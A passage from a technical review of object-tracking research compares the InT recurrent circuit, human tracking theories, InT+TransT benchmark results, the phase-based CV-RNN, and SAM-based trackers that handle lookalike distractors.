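People and InT could fail on the same videos because those videos are hard. In a set of 100 videos, 60 might be so easy that everyone gets them right, while the other 40 contain a crossing that no one can resolve, so everyone guesses. Two observers would then each score about 80% and agree on about 80 videos, which gives a kappa of 0.375, even if they follow the dots in completely different ways. Kappa could be higher if some crossings mislead nearly everyone in the same direction.

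The versions of InT with parts removed partly control for this, because they were tested on the same videos and matched people's answers less well. But they were also less accurate on the harder tests, which by itself lowers agreement. A better control would be an unrelated model with the same accuracy as InT, tested on enough videos to compare only those with equally difficult crossings.

A model built on other principles can also reproduce human results on a different tracking task. Peters, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *Human-like multiple object tracking through occlusion via gaze-following*, asked nine people to follow two to four pictures of objects that sometimes passed behind a bar. Their model gives each object its own slot and predicts its next position with a Kalman filter, much as SORT does. Without noise, it beat people in every condition. When the researchers blurred its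 input away from where each participant was looking, the pattern of its accuracy across conditions became much more like people's.

This model uses explicit predictions of motion, which InT does not have built in. Its match to human performance is less demanding than InT's, since Peters and colleagues compared average accuracy across conditions and gave the model people's eye movements. Still, it shows that very different mechanisms can produce similar performance.

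### Rival accounts of human tracking

Whether InT tracks as people do also depends on how people track, which psychologists still dispute. Pylyshyn's visual indexing theory holds that early vision keeps a separate pointer on each target. If so, an observer who follows several targets should know which is which.

People often forget which target is which, even when they track the targets successfully. Pylyshyn (2004), in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, gave each target a label, such as a number, and found that people were poor at recalling the labels of targets they had followed. They tended to lose the identities when targets came close together, and mixed up two targets more often than a target and a distractor. After ten seconds of tracking, they picked out about 70% of the targets but labelled only 30% correctly, according to Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple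 Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*.

Ayare and Srivastava tested whether people mislabel objects because the objects pass close to each other. They kept all objects at least 4 degrees of visual angle apart and moved them as in a shell game, at speeds each of their 12 participants could follow. Even in trials where participants found every target, they mislabelled about 15% of them with three targets and 20% with four. If pointers never slipped, there should have been no such errors. But the researchers caution that 4 degrees may not be enough to stop pointers from slipping, and that people may have pointers they can use for tracking but not for recalling labels.

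In their own model, an observer keeps a map of attended positions and repeatedly moves each one to the nearest object. Only their positions distinguish the attended objects from one another. Despite its name, Index-and-Track resembles this account at least as much as it resembles Pylyshyn's. Its attention is also a map of positions, and after a crossing the map shows two dots without marking which was the target. PathTracker can't settle the dispute, because it has only one target and observers never have to tell several apart.

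Ayare and Srivastava found that when objects could cross paths, their model could handle only about half the speed that people could, even with a single target. To explain the gap, they added a process that uses velocity to predict the position of one object at a time. They cite an experiment by Howe and Holcombe in which predictable motion helped people follow two targets but not four. PathTracker has only one target, so people might well use momentum to follow it, a strategy that InT's attention maps seem to rule out for the circuit.

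The two strategies should lead to different errors. If people follow both dots after a crossing and accept either one, they should rarely miss a target that reaches the goal, and should wrongly answer yes mainly when the distractor at the goal has crossed the target. If they use momentum, they should both miss targets and wrongly answer yes, mostly after crossings where the two dots were heading in nearly the same direction.

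## Does tracking by motion help when appearance changes or the video is natural?

Objects outside the laboratory are seldom identical, and they often change appearance as they turn, bend or pass into shadow. PathTracker can't show whether tracking by continuity is useful under these conditions, so Linsley and colleagues tested this by adding InT to TransT, which they considered the best object tracker of the time.

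### Joining InT to a tracker that matches pictures

Chen, Yan and colleagues introduced TransT in *Transformer Tracking* (2021). TransT takes a template image, which shows the target, and a search region from the current frame. An image network turns both into grids of features. For each position in the search region, attention layers compute a query (a list of numbers) and compare it with a similar list for each position in the template. TransT then classifies each position in the search region as target or background and estimates a box around the target.

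Linsley and colleagues call TransT a pure appearance-based approach, but it also makes some use of position. After scoring the possible boxes, it lowers the scores of those far from the target's last position. This is a crude form of continuity because it ignores which way the target was moving.

The hybrid, InT+TransT, contains two InT circuits. The first starts from a mask of the target's position in the first frame and then receives the image features of later frames. It adjusts TransT's queries for the search region:

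new query = query + gate × correction

The correction comes from InT's excitatory memory, and the gate is a number between 0 and 1 for each position. The hybrid computes the gate from the strength of TransT's previous query, used as a measure of confidence, and from how well that query agrees with InT's memory. Linsley and colleagues intend the gate to open only when TransT is unsure and disagrees with InT, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because training sets its weights. The second InT circuit receives the first one's output and sends feedback to it, which should help keep InT's and TransT's tracks aligned.

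InT can use appearance here, unlike in PathTracker, because its input describes what each part of the picture looks like. If the hybrid beats TransT, InT may be helping by tracking the target's motion or by storing how the target looked a few frames ago.

The researchers added InT circuits to a fully trained TransT. They trained the circuits and, at a much lower learning rate, two parts of TransT. TransT had learned from pairs of frames up to 100 frames apart, and the hybrid also received frames from in between. Memory limits kept these sequences to 8 frames. For comparison, they trained another version on single frames.

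### How much the hybrid gained

The table compares the trackers on three large collections of natural video. Normalised precision measures how close the centre of the predicted box is to the centre of the true box, relative to the object's size. Average overlap measures how much the two boxes overlap. For the last three rows, the researchers altered the GOT-10K test videos.

| Test | TransT | InT+TransT, single frames | InT+TransT, 8-frame sequences |
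|---|---|---|---|
| TrackingNet (normalised precision) | 86.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| LaSOT (normalised precision) | 73.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| GOT-10K (average overlap) | 72.3 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| GOT-10K, colours inverted in every search frame | 40.7 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| GOT-10K, colours inverted in random frames | 57.5 | 37.8 | 62.5 |
| GOT-10K, random occluders | 55.2 | 25.4 | 56.9 |

InT+TransT took first place on TrackingNet in 2021, 0.8 points ahead of TransT. A version trained on single frames gained 0.6 points over TransT, so training on sequences explains little of the improvement. Those 0.6 points could come from the added circuits or from further training, since the comparison was with the original TransT. On LaSOT's area under the curve, another measure of overlap, InT+TransT scored 65.0 and TransT scored 64.9. Without error bars, that difference and the one on GOT-10K are best treated as ties.

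The altered videos give better evidence for the hybrid, which beat TransT by 1.7 to 5 points. Training on sequences made a much bigger difference here, but mainly because the version trained on single frames did far worse than TransT. Apparently, an InT circuit that had never learned to carry information between frames made tracking worse.

Inverting the colours of every search frame leaves the frames as similar to one another as before, but they no longer match the template. A tracker that relied on continuity should therefore lose little accuracy. The hybrid lost 29 points, almost as many as TransT, which lost 32, so it evidently still depended heavily on appearance.

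Linsley and colleagues also broke down the LaSOT scores by the difficulties in each video. The hybrid did better with clutter (58.8 against 57.9), objects that change shape (68.0 against 67.0) and changes in lighting (66.3 against 65.2). It did worse with fast motion (49.2 against 51.0), objects that leave the view (57.4 against 58.2) and partial occlusion (61.6 against 62.0). So the small advantage it had with artificial occluders on GOT-10K did not appear with real partial occlusion.

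The loss on fast motion may come from the short reach of InT's connections, about 16 pixels in a 256-pixel search region. Delay is another possible cause. *A Theory-grounded Hybrid Neural Network Integrating Complementary Estimation Mechanisms* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines an appearance matcher with a different brain-inspired circuit, in which a bump of activity slides across a map to follow the target. Its analysis shows that the bump gives steadier estimates than the matcher but lags behind the target. The hybrid beat the matcher alone on nine benchmarks. But the matcher was SiamFC, from 2016, which had much more room for improvement than TransT, scoring 33.6 on LaSOT against TransT's 64.9.

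Linsley and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that appearance-free strategies brought "relatively modest gains over the state of the art". They suggest that the difficulty is deciding when to rely on appearance, and they describe their gate as "potentially naive".

### Objects that change as they move

Natural videos combine many kinds of change, which makes it hard to tell what a tracker relies on. In *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony*, Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues controlled these changes separately. Their test, FeatureTracker, uses the same task as PathTracker, with 10 distractors and 32 frames, but the objects' colours drift steadily through the spectrum and their shapes grow or shrink by fixed rules.

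The researchers recruited 50 people and trained each network on 100,000 videos. The training videos used half of the colour spectrum and shapes that grew. The test videos combined familiar or new colours with familiar or new shapes. People scored between 81% and 86% on all four combinations.

In a second experiment, the researchers held colour, shape or both constant. People scored 92% when both changed, 89% when only shape changed, 86% when only colour changed and 79% when neither did. When neither changes, all the objects are identical green squares, as in PathTracker. When colours and shapes vary, the objects usually differ from one another at any given moment, and each looks much as it did a frame earlier, so people could use appearance to help tell the target from a distractor after a crossing.

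All the networks except the two transformers matched or beat people on familiar colours, whether the shapes were familiar or new. With new colours, every network except the group's new one, the CV-RNN, fell close to chance. InT was among those that fell, so a circuit that can track identical dots can't necessarily track objects regardless of how they look. InT's accuracy was also outside the human range on the identical green squares, though it had matched people on PathTracker when trained on that task.

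The networks' first layers had never processed the new colours and may have passed on poor information about where the objects were, so the failure with those colours doesn't prove that the networks tracked by colour. When the researchers trained the first layer on the full spectrum beforehand, both InT and the CV-RNN improved, though the CV-RNN stayed ahead.

In a further test that avoids this problem, Muzellec and colleagues kept the training colours but made them change at irregular speeds, so an object's colour was a poor guide to its colour in later frames. People did just as well, but most of the networks did much worse. Making the paths more erratic instead lowered people's accuracy. Some networks lost less accuracy from erratic paths than from irregular colours.

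This comparison, which PathTracker can't provide, supports the claim that many video models rely on appearance where people rely on motion. However, the networks had learned from videos in which colour was a reliable cue, and they might have learned to track by motion if trained on different videos.

### Marking the target with a phase

The CV-RNN (complex-valued recurrent neural network) is InT with a different attention unit. The unit is based on a neuroscience theory that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony. To imitate this synchrony, it uses complex numbers, which can be pictured as arrows with a length and an angle. The length represents features such as colour, and the angle, called the phase, marks which object those features belong to.

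The circuit computes attention as

aₜ = σ(N(|z′ₜ + e′ₜ + φₜ|))

Here z′ and e′ are complex versions of the current input and the excitatory memory, and φ is a complex memory that the circuit carries from frame to frame. The vertical bars give the length of the combined arrow, N rescales the result, and σ is the same sigmoid as in InT. Two arrows of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way and cancel out if they point in opposite directions. Activity that shares a phase can therefore raise attention, while activity with different phases can lower it. The target kept its own phase as it moved and changed in videos that the CV-RNN answered correctly, but that phase jumped from object to object in videos that it got wrong.

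The CV-RNN performed as well as people when the colours were familiar, whether the shapes were familiar or new, and in every condition of the second experiment, including the one with identical green squares. With new colours, it did clearly better than the other networks but worse than people. Its pattern of errors was also the closest to people's overall.

The comparison with InT isn't entirely fair, though. The researchers trained the CV-RNN with a second objective, which rewarded it for giving the target, the distractors and the background different phases. They computed this objective from masks that showed where the target was in every frame. The other networks learned only from whether each final answer was right. Without the extra objective, the CV-RNN didn't learn to use phase properly.

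A larger version of InT did no better than the original, so the CV-RNN's advantage doesn't come from its extra weights. But the masks could account for much of that advantage. Ye and colleagues found on the shell game that even a suitable recurrent network failed unless its training included the ball's position along the way. Training InT to report the target's position in every frame would show how much the phases contribute.

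The CV-RNN also stayed ahead when the researchers added moving backgrounds or textured objects, but they left natural video for later work.

### Lookalikes in natural video today

The leading trackers now score well above InT+TransT's 87.5 on TrackingNet. In June 2026, Wizwand's *SOTA Visual Object Tracking benchmarks and papers with code* still listed MCITrack-L384 first, with a normalised precision of 92.1. This tracker, from December 2024, uses context from earlier in the video. In *Models as Tools*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported that their system, ACTrack, beats the strongest trackers on TrackingNet, LaSOT and GOT-10K.

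ACTrack combines an appearance matcher with SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in pictures and video. SAM 3 follows the target into the new frame, and its outline determines where the matcher searches. SAM 3 then picks out similar objects in that area to check whether its outline and the matcher's box mark the same object. If they mark different objects for several frames, a vision-language model compares both with the original target and chooses between them.

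Like InT+TransT, ACTrack pairs a matcher with a second source of evidence and steps in when the two disagree. But its second source, SAM 3, also uses appearance. SAM 3 follows objects by comparing each frame with stored views of them, although Cai and colleagues call part of its role a "motion tool". The final decision also depends on which candidate looks more like the target. ACTrack's success is therefore better evidence for combining models than for tracking by motion alone.

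Standard benchmarks can understate how much trouble lookalikes cause, because many of their videos have become easy. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) introduces DiDi, a set of 180 videos chosen from existing collections to focus on the hard cases. In each video, at least a third of the frames contain large areas that an image network rated as similar to the target. Quality in the table is an overall score out of 1.

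| Tracker | Quality on DiDi | Frames tracked successfully |
|---|---|---|
| TransT | 0.465 | 67.8% |
| SAM 2.1 | 0.649 | 88.7% |
| SAMURAI | 0.680 | 93.0% |
| DAM4SAM | 0.694 | 94.4% |

SAM 2.1 is an earlier model in the same family as SAM 3, and the last two trackers are modified versions of SAM 2.1. Videnović and colleagues show it switching to the wrong zebra when other zebras partly hide the target, and to the wrong fish when a similar one swims in front.

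SAMURAI is the closest thing to a test of motion information in these videos. It predicts the target's movement with a Kalman filter, as SORT does, and uses the prediction to choose among SAM 2.1's candidate outlines and to decide which frames to store in memory. These changes raised the quality score by 0.031, though some of that gain may come from storing better frames rather than directly from the motion prediction.

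Videnović and colleagues' own method, DAM4SAM, gained slightly more without predicting motion. For each frame, SAM 2.1 produces three candidate outlines and keeps the one it rates highest. The researchers noticed that shortly before SAM 2.1 switched to a lookalike, one of the rejected outlines already covered the lookalike. DAM4SAM uses this as a warning sign and stores the frame while the chosen outline is still correct, which later helps it tell the target from that lookalike.

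Lookalikes in natural video usually differ a little, so a tracker can often succeed through better recognition. DiDi would still be a more informative test of InT+TransT than the three benchmarks Linsley and colleagues used in 2021. Videnović and colleagues compared two trackers, one of which explicitly handles distractors, and found that they differed by 4% on GOT-10K but by 15% on DiDi. If InT does help with lookalikes, much of the benefit could have been missed by testing on the standard benchmarks.

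Hand-written motion rules may also add less as models improve. In *SAM3RL*, Čížek, Straka and colleagues (2026) transferred SAMURAI, DAM4SAM and similar methods to SAM 3. The methods brought limited improvements in tracking, and did worse than unmodified SAM 3 on most benchmarks that score detailed outlines.

Čížek and colleagues instead trained a small network to decide which stored frame to discard, rewarding it when the tracker's later outlines or boxes were more accurate. Its inputs describe the target's appearance, position and size in each stored frame, the frame's age and the tracker's confidence. The resulting tracker, SAM3RL, beat SAM 3 on 11 of 12 benchmarks. It gained 3.6 points on the 2026 edition of VOTS, a yearly tracking challenge whose videos include lookalikes, occlusions and targets that leave and return. Since the network can use both appearance and position, these results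 don't show which mattered more.
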